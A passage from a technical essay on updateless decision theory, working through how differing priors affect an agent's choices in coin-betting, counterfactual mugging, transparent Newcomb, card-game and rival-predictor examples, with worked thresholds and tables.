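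| Net heads | First agent's probability of 0.7 | Second agent's probability of 0.7 | First agent bets on | Second agent bets on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | either | tails |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.02 | heads | tails |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.11 | heads | tails |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.41 | heads | tails |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.62 | heads | heads |
| 11 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | heads | heads |

Both agents chose their plans before the first toss. The first plans to bet on heads whenever heads are ahead, and the second whenever heads are at least six ahead. Leaving ties aside, the plans differ only when heads are ahead by one to five.

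If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the lead grows by 0.4 per toss on average, so it takes 15 tosses on average to reach six. The agents then make the same bet, although they still assign different probabilities, about 0.99 and 0.62, to the chance of heads being 0.7. The second agent doesn't reach 0.99 until the lead is eleven, after 27 or 28 tosses on average. The lead may fall back below six for a while, but even in an endless series the agents bet on opposite sides only 12.5 times on average.

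Actions can agree this early because an agent with only a few options needs to know only roughly what to believe. In Evans's treatment of hypothesis testing, where the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the best decision is to accept the hypothesis with the higher posterior probability, whether that probability is 0.62 or 0.99.

Pruss (2012), in *Priors don't wash out*, objects that talk of washout is false or at least deeply misleading. Sam gives a proposition a prior probability of 0.1 and Jennifer gives it 0.9. They see the same evidence and agree on what it means. By the time Sam reaches 0.99, Jennifer is at about 0.99988. Sam never catches up because the evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same number, so Jennifer's odds are always 81 times Sam's.

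In the coin example, the ratio between the agents' odds is always 99, which affects behaviour only as a fixed delay. Each net head multiplies both agents' odds by 7/3, so a factor of 99 corresponds to about 5.4 net heads. The second agent therefore needs five or six more net heads than the first to reach the odds required for any given decision. If an action is worth taking only at odds above 10,000 to 1, the first agent takes it after 11 net heads and the second after 17.

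Pruss's point does limit the washout of behaviour, because at any moment the agents would still choose differently on some possible bet. After ten net heads, their odds that the coin's probability of heads is 0.7 rather than 0.3 are about 4,784 to 1 and 48 to 1, so only the first would accept a bet that wins $1 if it is 0.7 and loses $1,000 if it is 0.3. But for any one bet with fixed stakes, enough evidence for either value will bring them to the same choice. Savage likewise claimed only that evidence leads people to similar opinions, not identical ones.

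Beliefs can lag much further behind behaviour when the coin could have any bias. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who initially gives heads a probability of 1/9 and an optimist who gives it 8/9, both watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their probabilities still differ by 0.23 for some event defined over the infinite sequence of future tosses, but their forecasts for the next toss differ by only 7/609, or about 0.01. If they bet on each toss at even money, both would bet on heads whenever heads led by more than seven, a lead that takes about 27 tosses to reach.

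A fair coin would be an exception. The lead of heads over tails keeps returning to the range between minus seven and seven, where the sceptic bets on tails and the optimist on heads, so they would keep disagreeing from time to time forever. At even money, though, both bets are equally good, so these disagreements cost nothing on average.

### What the prior still fixes

The prior determines what the agent does before much evidence has arrived, and the results can be permanent. If the coin's probability of heads is 0.7, then each time the two agents bet differently, the second loses 40 cents on average and the first wins 40 cents. Over the 12.5 bets on which they differ, the second agent falls $10 behind on average, and betting correctly afterwards does not close this gap. If the probability is 0.3, the second agent's prior helps it, because an early run of heads misleads only the first agent.

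The prior also affects how much evidence the agent collects. In a 1949 paper, Blackwell, Kenneth Arrow and Meyer Girshick studied a decision-maker who can, at each stage, either stop and act or pay for another observation. Suppose our two agents can win $1 by guessing the coin's probability of heads, and can first watch as many tosses as they like for one cent each. A single toss raises the first agent's chance of guessing correctly from 0.5 to 0.7, so it is well worth a cent. The second agent is already 99% sure that the answer is 0.3. It buys no tosses, because even complete certainty would be worth only one cent to it, and it would need at least six tosses before it could change its guess.

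If the answer is 0.7, the second agent guesses wrong and never sees the evidence that would have corrected it. With a prize of $1,000, certainty would be worth up to $10, and the second agent would do well to buy 25 tosses for 25 cents. The convergence theorems describe what happens as evidence accumulates, but whether the agent buys that evidence depends partly on its prior and the stakes.

Finally, the prior determines how highly the agent rates its plan in advance. In the rainbow example, the agent chooses the same plan with an even prior as with a prior of 0.999 on rainbow-world, but it rates the plan at 95 with the first and 99.99 with the second. More evidence cannot remove this difference, because both ratings are averages over everything the agent might see.

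Blackwell and Dubins caution that their theorem applies to forecasts that take the observations into account. Forecasts made without them need not merge. Before the first toss, the first agent gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss, including the millionth, while the second agent gives it 0.304.

An updateless agent keeps using these original probabilities to compare plans. When the second agent bets on heads after six net heads, it is following the plan it chose with its prior of 0.01, and it has not replaced that prior with 0.62. An agent with an even prior would choose a plan that includes the same bet after that history.

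The discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a sense in which an updateless agent can still be said to learn. Let P₀ be the original prior and Pₙ the prior updated on the first n observations. The agent learns in this sense if, for each n, there is a time after which all its decisions agree with the best plan under Pₙ. When there are no links between branches, an updateless agent meets this requirement as soon as it has made the n observations, because from then on the best plans under P₀ and Pₙ prescribe the same actions, apart from ties.

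## How links between branches bring the prior back

The AI that sees either rainbow-world or puppy-world can ignore how likely each world was, because its instruction for one world has no effect in the other. In counterfactual mugging, however, what the agent would do on tails changes what it receives on heads, so an agent that plans in advance must weigh a loss on tails against a gain on heads, using its prior.

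### What counts as a link

A complete course of events is everything that happens from beginning to end, including what the agent receives. There is a cross-branch link from a history h if, for some policy, changing only the action it prescribes at h changes the probability of some complete course of events that never passes through h.

In counterfactual mugging, let h be the history in which the coin has landed tails and Omega asks for $100. The course "heads, and Omega pays $10,000" never passes through h. With a fair coin, its probability is one half if the agent would pay at h and zero if the agent would refuse, so there is a link. If we described a course only by how the coin landed, the same link would appear as a change in the value of heads. The earlier definition therefore includes both probability and value.

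The ordinary consequences of a choice do not link branches. Buying a newspaper changes what the walker reads and perhaps how the walk goes, but these effects all occur after the purchase, in branches where the walker faces that choice.

It doesn't matter how the link arises. A counterparty might run a copy of the agent, read its source code, or simply know it well. Cooper and colleagues give a general formal setting in which parts of the environment depend on the agent's policy through arbitrary functions. But the probabilities in the definition come from the agent's prior, so its plan depends on whether it believes in the link. An agent that is sure Omega cannot predict anything sees no reason to pay.

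### Splitting a plan's value in two

For any history h, a policy's expected utility has one part from courses of events that pass through h and another from those that do not:

EU(π) = P(h) · E[u | h] + P(not h) · E[u | not h]

All four quantities are calculated with the prior, on the assumption that the agent follows π.

As in the earlier proof, if h has no link to another branch, changing the action at h affects only E[u | h], which an updating agent maximises when it reaches h.

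With a link, the action at h can also change E[u | not h], P(h), or both. In counterfactual mugging it changes only E[u | not h]. For problems of that kind, suppose that action a is best at h according to the posterior, and that action b is worth ℓ less there but raises E[u | not h] by g. Then b belongs in the better plan if

P(not h) · g > P(h) · ℓ, or equivalently P(not h) / P(h) > ℓ / g.

The ratio P(not h) / P(h) is the prior odds against the agent reaching h. An updating agent at h gives h probability one, which makes these odds zero, so it always chooses a. An updateless agent keeps the prior odds, so two updateless agents that started with different odds may choose differently even if they agree on ℓ, g, and everything that has happened.

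### Counterfactual mugging with any prior

Nesov's coin is fair. To make room for other priors, suppose Omega says only that it tossed a coin, and let p be the agent's prior probability of heads. A plan to pay on tails gains $10,000 with probability p and loses $100 with probability 1 − p, while a plan to refuse is worth nothing. The agent should therefore plan to pay if

10,000p > 100(1 − p),

which holds if p is above 1/101, or about 0.0099. At p = 0.5 the plan to pay is worth $4,950, as *Counterfactual Mugging* calculates.

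Two updateless agents face this choice, one with p = 0.5 and the other with p = 0.005. For the second agent, paying would gain an average of $50 from heads and lose an average of $99.50 from tails, so it plans to refuse. Omega then shows both agents that the coin landed tails. Both are now certain of it and know that handing over $100 will bring them nothing, but the first agent still pays and the second refuses.

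As with Omega's weekly requests, later evidence about the coin will not make their choices converge, because they act on the odds they assigned before observing anything.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two sums. If Omega asks for c and would have paid R, the agent should pay when its prior probability for the side of the coin on which Omega pays is above c/(c + R). The threshold is 1/11 in the version Demski and colleagues use, where Omega asks for $10 and the prize is $100. It is 1/10,001 if Omega asks for $100 and the prize is a million dollars. An agent whose prior probability for that side is 0.05 would pay in the million-dollar version and in Nesov's, but not in the $10 version.

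In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, Nesov asks why the usual calculation gives each side of the coin probability one half when the coin has already landed. Omega said the coin was fair, so each side had that probability before the toss. Nesov makes the question harder by adding that the coin may be deterministic, so that in nearly all of reality it lands tails and Omega never considers paying. In that case, the one half describes only what the agent did not know beforehand.

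### Updating without dropping the other branches

An agent can update on what it sees and still follow its original plan if it keeps the parts of the formula that updating normally discards. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel built such an update into infra-Bayesianism, a framework for agents whose environment is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. In an interview on the AI alignment research podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains that each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set.

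If such an agent simply updates every distribution in the set on its observations, it may abandon its plan, like the agent betting on Siniscalchi's urn. Kosoy's example is counterfactual mugging, where an agent that sees the coin land one way forgets about the other. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach two numbers to each distribution. One is a factor, P(h), which is the prior probability of ending up in the current branch. The other is a constant, P(not h) · E[u | not h], which is the expected utility from the branches that did not happen. After the update, an action's value under a given distribution is the factor times E[u | h], plus the constant, which is the two-part formula again.

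If the agent uses a single distribution that does not depend on its policy, it can drop both numbers, because neither changes how its actions rank. With a set of distributions, the constants can differ between distributions, and the agent's action affects which distribution is the worst case.

To represent a predictor, Kosoy lets Omega make any prediction, but assumes that a false prediction leads to a state of infinite utility. The agent never observes a false prediction, so its observations never contradict this assumption. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it plans as if the prediction will be correct.

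With Nesov's sums and a prior p on heads, the method has the agent consider two possibilities after tails. The factor is 1 − p in both, but the constant is 10,000p if Omega predicted that the agent would pay and zero if Omega predicted that it would refuse.

| | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10,000p − 100(1 − p) | infinite | 10,000p − 100(1 − p) |
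| Refuse | infinite | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays if p is above 1/101, the same threshold as before. It knows the coin landed tails, but its calculation still includes p. If it had discarded the factor and the constant, it would have compared losing $100 with losing nothing.

### Newcomb's problem with a closed box and an open one

A link can also work through P(h), the chance of reaching history h. The best-known example is a variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the original, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box.

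Newcomb's original problem has a predictor but no link between branches. The agent learns nothing about the contents of the opaque box before choosing, so its history is the same whether the box is full or empty, and every relevant course of events is consistent with that history. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about how to calculate E[u | h] for each action. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what is in the box and recommends one-boxing, while causal decision theory holds the contents fixed and recommends taking both boxes.

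If the agent treats its choice as connected to the prediction, evidence eventually outweighs its prior, as it ordinarily would. Suppose the agent is unsure whether it faces a perfect predictor or someone who fills the box by tossing a fair coin. One-boxing is better if the probability that it faces the predictor is above 1/1,000. An agent that starts with a probability of 1/10,000 would take both boxes at first. But a coin matches a person's choice only half the time, so each correct prediction the agent sees about somebody else doubles the odds that it faces the predictor. After four correct predictions in a row, the agent would one-box.

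*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. If the predictor instead had to predict whether the agent will in fact one-box, an agent could make either prediction wrong by one-boxing only when the large box is empty. Predicting what the agent would do on seeing the box full avoids this contradiction, because it is a prediction about the agent's policy, and no policy can make a correct prediction of this kind impossible.

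An agent that sees a full box is in a different history from one that sees an empty box, and what it would do on seeing a full box affects which one it sees. Evidential decision theory now recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does, because once the agent sees the million, its choice is no longer evidence about whether the money is there. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the predictor is right 99% of the time. A policy of always taking both boxes then earns $11,000 on average, while a policy of taking only the large box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty earns $990,010.

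Let r be the agent's prior probability that a perfect predictor of this kind determines whether the large box is full. Otherwise, a fair coin determines it. When the large box is empty, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The two policies for a full box compare as follows.

| | One-box on a full box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of seeing a full box | (1 + r)/2 | (1 − r)/2 |
| Value if the box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
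| Value if the box is empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent's choice at the full box has no effect on what an empty box is worth. It only changes how likely the agent is to see a full one. One-boxing gains $999,000 if there is a predictor, and costs $1,000 if a coin has filled the box. It is therefore the better plan if

999,000r > 500(1 − r),

which holds if r is above 1/1,999, or about 0.0005. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the threshold rises only slightly, to about 0.00051.

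An agent with r = 0.01 will therefore leave the extra $1,000, and an agent with r = 0.0001 will take it. Both see the full box and know that taking the small one as well would make them $1,000 richer. Their current beliefs about the predictor don't affect this comparison. An agent that one-boxes can treat the full box as evidence for the predictor, which raises its probability from r to 2r/(1 + r), but the extra $1,000 would be there in either case. The agent can work out how much its willingness to leave the money was worth only by using the prior value of r.

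Counterfactual blackmail has the same structure, since a policy of refusing makes the virus less likely to appear. As an intuition for such cases, Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the agent acts as if it cannot tell whether it is really observing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

Kosoy's way of representing predictors also fails in transparent Newcomb. Suppose the predictor is certain to be perfect, and it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the large one full. It leaves the large box empty, so the agent never sees a full one and the prediction is never tested. A false prediction therefore never leads to the state of infinite utility, and in the worst case an agent that would one-box gets $1,000, the same as an agent that would take both. The method needs a condition called pseudo-causality, which Kosoy describes on AXRP as requiring that outcomes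 do not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. The method does work for the version in which the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. If the predictor wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes, it shows the agent an empty box, and the agent can prove the prediction false by one-boxing.

### Links that leave no room for the prior

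Different priors can lead to the same action even when branches are linked. A card game in *Embedded Agency* shows this. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability x that the card is high, and Alice loses x² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses x² if the card is low and (1 − x)² if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes. He can't see Alice, but he reasons well about what she would do.

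Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob states zero and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. This link exists only because Bob tries to guess well, not because anyone in the game sets out to test Alice or reward her for her policy.

Let q be the prior probability of a high card, which Alice and Bob agree on. If Alice always hides her card, Bob learns nothing and states q, so she loses q² on average. If she shows only low cards, she loses nothing on those and a dollar on each high card, so she loses q on average. Since q² is smaller than q for every q strictly between zero and one, Alice should hide her card whatever the odds. Hiding costs her 25 cents instead of 50 at q = 0.5, a hundredth of a cent instead of a cent at q = 0.01, and just over 98 cents instead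 of 99 at q = 0.99.

*Embedded Agency* calls the card game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. In both, a good plan conflicts with the best action at the moment of choice, but the prior affects them differently. In counterfactual mugging, the payment is always $100, so paying stops being worthwhile when heads is improbable enough. In the card game, hiding a low card costs q², which shrinks as high cards become rarer, because Bob has less reason to suspect one. It shrinks fast enough that hiding is always worthwhile.

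This relies on Bob and Alice having the same prior. If Bob thinks the odds are even regardless of what Alice believes, hiding always costs her 25 cents, and hiding is the better plan only if her q is above 0.25.

A small change to the payoffs also makes the prior matter. Suppose Alice receives a reward of s dollars, less than one, whenever she shows a low card. Showing low cards now costs q − (1 − q)s on average, and hiding everything still costs q². Hiding is therefore better if

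q² < q − (1 − q)s,

which simplifies to q > s. With a reward of 20 cents, an Alice whose prior is 0.5 hides her low card, and an Alice whose prior is 0.1 shows it.

This comparison assumes that Alice must either always show low cards or never show them. Without links, an agent gains nothing by randomising, but Alice can gain from it here, because showing only some of her low cards earns part of the reward without making every hidden card look high. If she can randomise, her behaviour still depends on her prior, but it changes gradually. She should hide every low card only when q is at least √s, and show them more often the further q falls below that. With the 20-cent reward and a prior of 0.1, she should show about 86% of them.

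In another example from Soares and Fallenstein, the prior is irrelevant for a simpler reason. An artificial investor assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the investor perfectly. The researcher sends the investor a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or if there is a scandal and the investor would refuse.

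An investor that follows evidential decision theory pays when the message arrives. Given the message, paying implies no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing implies a scandal and a loss of $150 million. But the policy of paying costs $100 million whenever there is no scandal, and does nothing to prevent one. If t is the prior probability of a scandal, the expected loss in millions of dollars is 100(1 − t) + 150t for the policy of paying and 150t for the policy of refusing. Refusing is better for every t below one. The investor's policy strongly affects when it receives the message, so the branches are linked, but refusing never leaves it worse off whether or not there is a scandal, so it doesn't need to weigh one possibility against the other.

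### Rival predictors

The calculations so far assume that Omega exists and that the agent only has to consider both outcomes of the coin flip. An agent with one prior over everything must also consider other beings that respond to what it would do.

In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. A magic box contains No-mega with probability n and Omega with probability 1 − n. If it contains Omega, Omega plays its usual game with a fair coin. A plan to pay Omega is worth $4,950(1 − n) and a plan to refuse is worth $10,000n, so paying is better only if n is below 99/299, or about 0.33. Another commenter calculated a threshold of 9/29, or about 0.31, for a version in which Omega asks for a tenth of the prize.

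Suppose the box opens and Omega comes out. The agent now knows that it will not meet No-mega, just as it knows on tails that the coin did not land heads. If its prior gave the two beings equal probability, an updateless agent still refuses to pay, because under that prior refusing was worth an expected $5,000 and paying only $2,475.

Other commenters objected that one could invent beings to support any conclusion. For every No-mega there might be another being that rewards those who would pay, and the two cancel out if they are equally probable and offer equal rewards. Another reply was that the story includes Omega but not No-mega, so an agent that has met Omega should give Omega far more weight.

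The post *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* objects to this reply. The agent can become convinced that Omega is trustworthy only after meeting it. If the agent may update on the meeting, the post asks, why should it not also update on the coin? If it may not update on the meeting, it must follow whatever policy was best under the prior it had before it learned anything about the world. One respondent accepts this and says that an agent with a suitably broad prior would pay, because beings like Omega are more likely to exist than beings like No-mega. Another answers that the story stipulates Omega's trustworthiness to keep other possibilities out of the calculation, and that if they came back in, one should change the story.

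Changing the story is reasonable for comparing decision theories, but it doesn't help an agent choose a policy for the world it is in. In that situation, the post is right that whether an updateless agent pays depends on its original prior. The agent can still ignore any being that doesn't care how the agent would answer Omega.

### When different priors lead to different actions

In each of these problems, the agent compares two plans by the difference between their payoffs in each possible world, weighted by that world's prior probability. Paying Omega gains $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, relative to refusing. The plan to one-box on a full box, compared with two-boxing, gains $999,000 with a predictor, loses $1,000 if a coin fills the box, and makes no difference if a coin leaves it empty.

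The prior can matter only if these differences include both gains and losses. The action that is best for the agent in its current branch must therefore differ from the action that helps it in other branches. If Omega offered the agent $100 on tails, and paid $10,000 on heads to those who would have accepted, the branches would still be linked, but accepting would gain money in both, so every agent would accept whatever its prior.

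Reasonable priors must also fall on both sides of the threshold. Without the reward, the card game has no threshold between zero and one when Alice and Bob share a prior. Nesov's problem has a threshold at a 1/101 probability of heads, but the coin is supposed to be fair. Updateless agents that accept this and consider no beings other than Omega will all pay, even if they disagree slightly about the coin. An agent would refuse only if it were almost certain of tails in advance.

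Once rival predictors enter the calculation, reasonable priors can easily lead to different choices. With Nesov's payoffs, an updateless agent pays only if it originally considered Omega at least about twice as likely as No-mega. A fair coin doesn't settle that ratio, so two careful agents could disagree about it and act differently after meeting the same Omega and seeing the same coin toss.

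## Which evidence still counts when branches are linked

When an updateless agent decides whether to pay Omega, it gives no weight to the fact that the coin landed tails, but it can still use other things it has learned. For instance, if it has seen a long record of the coin's earlier tosses, that record should affect its plan. The evidence that counts in the ordinary way is the evidence the agent receives before its branches separate.

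### The last shared history

The last shared history, g, of two histories h and h′ is the longest history they have in common. In counterfactual mugging, the agent sees tails and Omega asks for money in h, the agent sees heads in h′, and g contains everything the agent observed before it saw the coin's result.

Suppose that choosing action b instead of a at h loses ℓ there on average, gains G on average at h′, and changes nothing else. (The gain is now a capital G, because g stands for the last shared history.) Then b belongs in the better plan if

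P(h′) · G > P(h) · ℓ.

The agent can reach h or h′ only by way of g, so P(h) = P(g) · P(h | g) and P(h′) = P(g) · P(h′ | g). The factor P(g) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

P(h′ | g) / P(h | g) > ℓ / G.

The left side is an exchange rate, the number of units at h that one unit at h′ is worth. Evidence up to g changes this rate as it changes any posterior. From evidence after g, the agent learns whether it is at h or h′, but this evidence does not change how likely the agent was to reach each one from g.

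The coin may land well before the branches separate. If the coin lies under a cup while the agent studies the record of its earlier tosses, the agent sees the same record whichever way the coin has landed, so the record belongs to g and counts in full.

The rule extends to everything the agent does after g. As in the earlier proof, a policy's expected utility is R + P(g) · V(g, π), where R is the contribution from courses of events that don't reach g and V(g, π) is the policy's expected utility from g onwards. If no choice after g affects R or P(g), the agent only needs to maximise V(g, π), which it calculates with its posterior at g. It can therefore plan everything after g using that posterior as a new prior.

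### What the agent learns after the branches separate

Later evidence can still matter in other ways. Each new observation gives the agent a longer history, and its plan can prescribe a different action for each history. The loss and the gain may also differ between histories.

Suppose that on tails Omega asks for a lottery ticket instead of $100, and the agent can first check what the ticket is worth. On heads, Omega draws a value v from the same distribution P as the ticket's value, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over a ticket worth v. If the coin is fair, a plan to give up tickets worth v loses v with probability ½ · P(v) and gains $10,000 with the same probability. The agent should therefore hand over any ticket worth less than $10,000 and keep the rest. Its choice depends on what it learns about the ticket, even though it ignores the result of the toss when it compares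 plans.

Even evidence about the coin can count after the toss. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 1% chance that Omega's coin is fair and a 99% chance that it has tails on both sides. The prior probability of heads is then 0.005, below the 1/101 needed to make paying worthwhile. But suppose that on tails Omega lets the agent examine the coin before answering, and on heads it predicts what the agent would have done after examining the same coin.

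A coin that lands heads must be ordinary, so on heads Omega considers only what the agent would do after learning that the coin is ordinary. Paying in that case loses $100 with probability 0.005 and gains $10,000 with probability 0.005. The best plan is to pay if the coin is ordinary and refuse if it has two tails. This plan is best under every prior that leaves an ordinary coin possible.

In general, a policy of paying after seeing some piece of evidence costs the agent money whenever it sees that evidence, and benefits the agent whenever a counterparty considers what it would do after seeing it. Evidence that the coin has two tails is therefore a reason to refuse, because Omega never considers that evidence in any world where it would pay out. Seeing tails is not a reason to refuse, because Omega considers what the agent would do after seeing tails every time the coin lands heads.

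### Several links at once

A choice may affect more than one other branch. Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin on Monday and, if it lands tails, another on Tuesday. If both land tails, Omega asks for $100. An agent that would pay in that case receives $30 if Monday's coin lands heads, and $50 if Monday's lands tails and Tuesday's lands heads.

| Course of events | Prior probability | Result of a plan to pay |
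|---|---|---|
| Monday heads | 1/2 | gain of $30 |
| Monday tails, Tuesday heads | 1/4 | gain of $50 |
| Both tails | 1/4 | loss of $100 |

Each link has its own last shared history. Before Monday's toss, heads on Monday was twice as likely as two tails, so the $30 counts double. Before Tuesday's toss, heads and tails were equally likely, so the $50 counts once. Together the gains are worth as much as $110 after two tails, which is more than the $100 payment, so the agent should pay. If it considered only the more recent link, it would compare $50 with $100 and refuse.

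The agent can add up the gains in this way only if they are independent. Suppose Omega may ask for the money by letter or by telephone, and pays out on heads only if the agent would agree in both cases. An agent that plans to refuse in one case gains nothing by agreeing in the other. As in the game with red and green buttons, it has to compare whole plans. Demski and colleagues exclude such problems with an assumption they call Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers that action alone. They find the resulting theorem unsatisfying because it depends so heavily on this assumption.

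The gain can also depend on how often the agent takes an action. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither for free. A predictor that works from samples of the agent's behaviour tries to put $3 in a box the agent will not take. If the agent takes a box with probability p, the predictor fills one at random with probability (1 − p)⁴. When a box is filled, taking one brings in $1.50 on average for the $1 paid. The agent can therefore profit from taking a box only if it does so rarely, and the best value of p is about 0.046.

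Finally, a choice after g may change the chance of reaching g. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.005, so that a plan to pay Omega $100 on tails loses $49.50 on average. A doorman admits only people who would pay, and gives each of them $60 on entry. Judged from inside the room, refusing is the better plan. But an agent that would refuse never gets in and receives nothing, while one that would pay makes $10.50 on average. The choice on tails is now linked to the branch in which the doorman turns the agent away, so the agent must compare the plans from before the doorman's decision.

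### Which earlier self to follow

In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky's account of learning refers to what the agent's past self would have wanted. But an agent has many past selves with different beliefs.

When two branches are linked, one answer is to use the beliefs of the latest self that did not yet know which branch would occur. This is the self at the last shared history, which agrees with the exchange-rate rule. Other selves are less suitable. The self that has just seen tails gives heads no weight and would refuse Omega whatever the prize. The self that has seen heads gives tails no weight and would want the agent to pay any sum on tails for a small prize on heads. That self is also not in the past of the agent that saw tails, so it could not have bound that agent to a plan.

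A self from long before g is a more serious candidate. If it can plan for every possible record, it will choose the same actions after g as the self at g would, because P(g) cancels. But if it has to fix a single action in advance, it will usually do better to wait, since a later choice can use what it has learned. In the example with rainbows and puppies, a plan that matched the world was worth 95, while the best single action was worth 50. Waiting also helps an agent that needs time to think, because its early plans may rest on poor estimates of which links exist. Waiting can be a mistake if the agent expects its later self to judge badly, or if a counterparty responds only to commitments made early.

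When there are several links, each may have a different latest self. On Tuesday, the self that has seen Monday's toss land tails can set the exchange rate for the second toss, but the agent would be wrong to let that self ignore the first toss.

The same advice works for the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where an agent should leave the extra $1,000 if its prior probability of facing a perfect predictor, rather than a coin, is above about 0.0005. Suppose the probability starts at 0.0001, and the agent watches other people play before its own boxes appear. Each time somebody finds the large box full and takes only that box, the odds that the agent faces a predictor double, because a coin would have filled the box only half the time. After two such people the probability is about 0.0004, so the agent would still take both boxes. After three it is about 0.0008, and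 the agent would leave the $1,000.

The agent's own full box does not count as a third case. If the agent planned to take only the large box, finding that box full would also double the odds, raising the probability from 0.0004 to 0.0008. But the agent's choice affects whether it sees a full box, so the full-box and empty-box branches separate when it looks. The last self that did not yet know which it would see assigned a probability of 0.0004.

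### A new toss every round

If the branches split again in every round, evidence from earlier rounds can overcome the prior. Suppose Omega repeats its original game every round, tossing the same coin and always showing the agent the result. When the coin lands heads, whether Omega pays depends only on whether the agent would have paid if it had landed tails in that round, after the same record of earlier rounds.

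Suppose also that the agent starts with a Beta(1, 999) prior over the coin's possible biases. With this prior, after s heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss lands heads is

(1 + s) / (1,000 + n).

The agent thus reasons as if it had already seen one head in a thousand tosses. In the first round, it gives heads a probability of 0.001 and plans to refuse. After 10 heads in 20 tosses, the probability is 11/1,020, or about 0.0108. This is above the threshold of 1/101, so it plans to pay if the next toss lands tails. With only nine heads in 20 tosses, the probability would be 10/1,020, just below the threshold.

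The last shared history for each round is the record of all earlier rounds. When toss 21 lands tails, the updateless agent still uses 11/1,020 to decide whether to pay. In round 22, it counts that tails along with the others. An updating agent refuses in every round because Omega asks for money only after that round's toss has landed tails.

An agent whose prior treats every bias as equally likely pays from the first round. If the coin is fair, the sceptical agent starts paying too after the tenth head, which usually takes about 20 tosses. It loses $4,950 on average each round it refuses, so its prior costs it about $99,000 in total, but after that the two agents act alike. If the coin lands heads less than one time in 101, refusing is the better policy, and both agents eventually adopt it.

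*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* says a theory of updateless agents should guarantee this kind of learning when the coins are independent. In this problem, it follows from the ordinary updateless calculation because no round is linked to the branches of an earlier one.

The agent can also learn whether the link exists, although it may have to pay to find out. Suppose it knows the coin is fair but thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that Omega ever pays out. In a single round, a plan to pay gains $5 and costs $50 on average. But an agent that always refuses receives nothing on heads whether or not Omega is honest, so it never learns which is true.

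If there are 1,000 rounds, the agent can do better by paying until the coin first lands heads, and then continuing only if Omega has paid out. It sees one tails on average before the first heads, so the test costs about $100. If Omega is honest, the agent makes about $4.95 million over the 1,000 rounds. Even if the chance that Omega is honest is only one in a thousand, this adds about $4,950 to the agent's expected winnings.

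### One toss and a hundred requests

The result is different in the weekly game from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, where a single toss settles every week's request or prize. By the hundredth request, an agent that has never refused has paid $9,900. The heads and tails branches shared a history only until the agent learned the result, a hundred weeks ago, so everything it has observed since belongs to the tails branch alone. If its prior was even, paying for the hundredth time adds ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 to the plan's expected value, the same amount as paying the first time. If the agent values later money less, both sums shrink by the same proportion and the comparison does not change.

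In the discussion of the post, one reader correctly says that the weekly requests resemble a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another correctly adds that the agent learns nothing relevant as the weeks go by. The last shared history stays fixed here, whereas in the game with a new toss each round it moves forward and includes more evidence every time. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* concedes that paying forever may feel foolish by the hundredth week, and then considers agents that eventually update on the coin. An agent that keeps to its original plan, however, has no reason to stop paying.

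This arithmetic assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the agent. Demski also considers an agent that starts with $500, faces five requests, and wants to maximise the product of its final wealth in the two branches.

| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
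| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best plan is to pay twice. Demski presents the product as the outcome of a bargain between the two branches, but an updateless agent with a prior of 0.5 on heads would make the same choice if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth. It would stop after two payments because each further $100 lowers its utility by more than the last, not because it has learned anything about the coin. If its prior on heads were 0.1 instead, it would pay only once.

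### Two worlds and a thousand observations

In the weekly game, the agent learns one relevant fact and then keeps seeing its consequences. A prior can also keep mattering when the agent collects a lot of new evidence.

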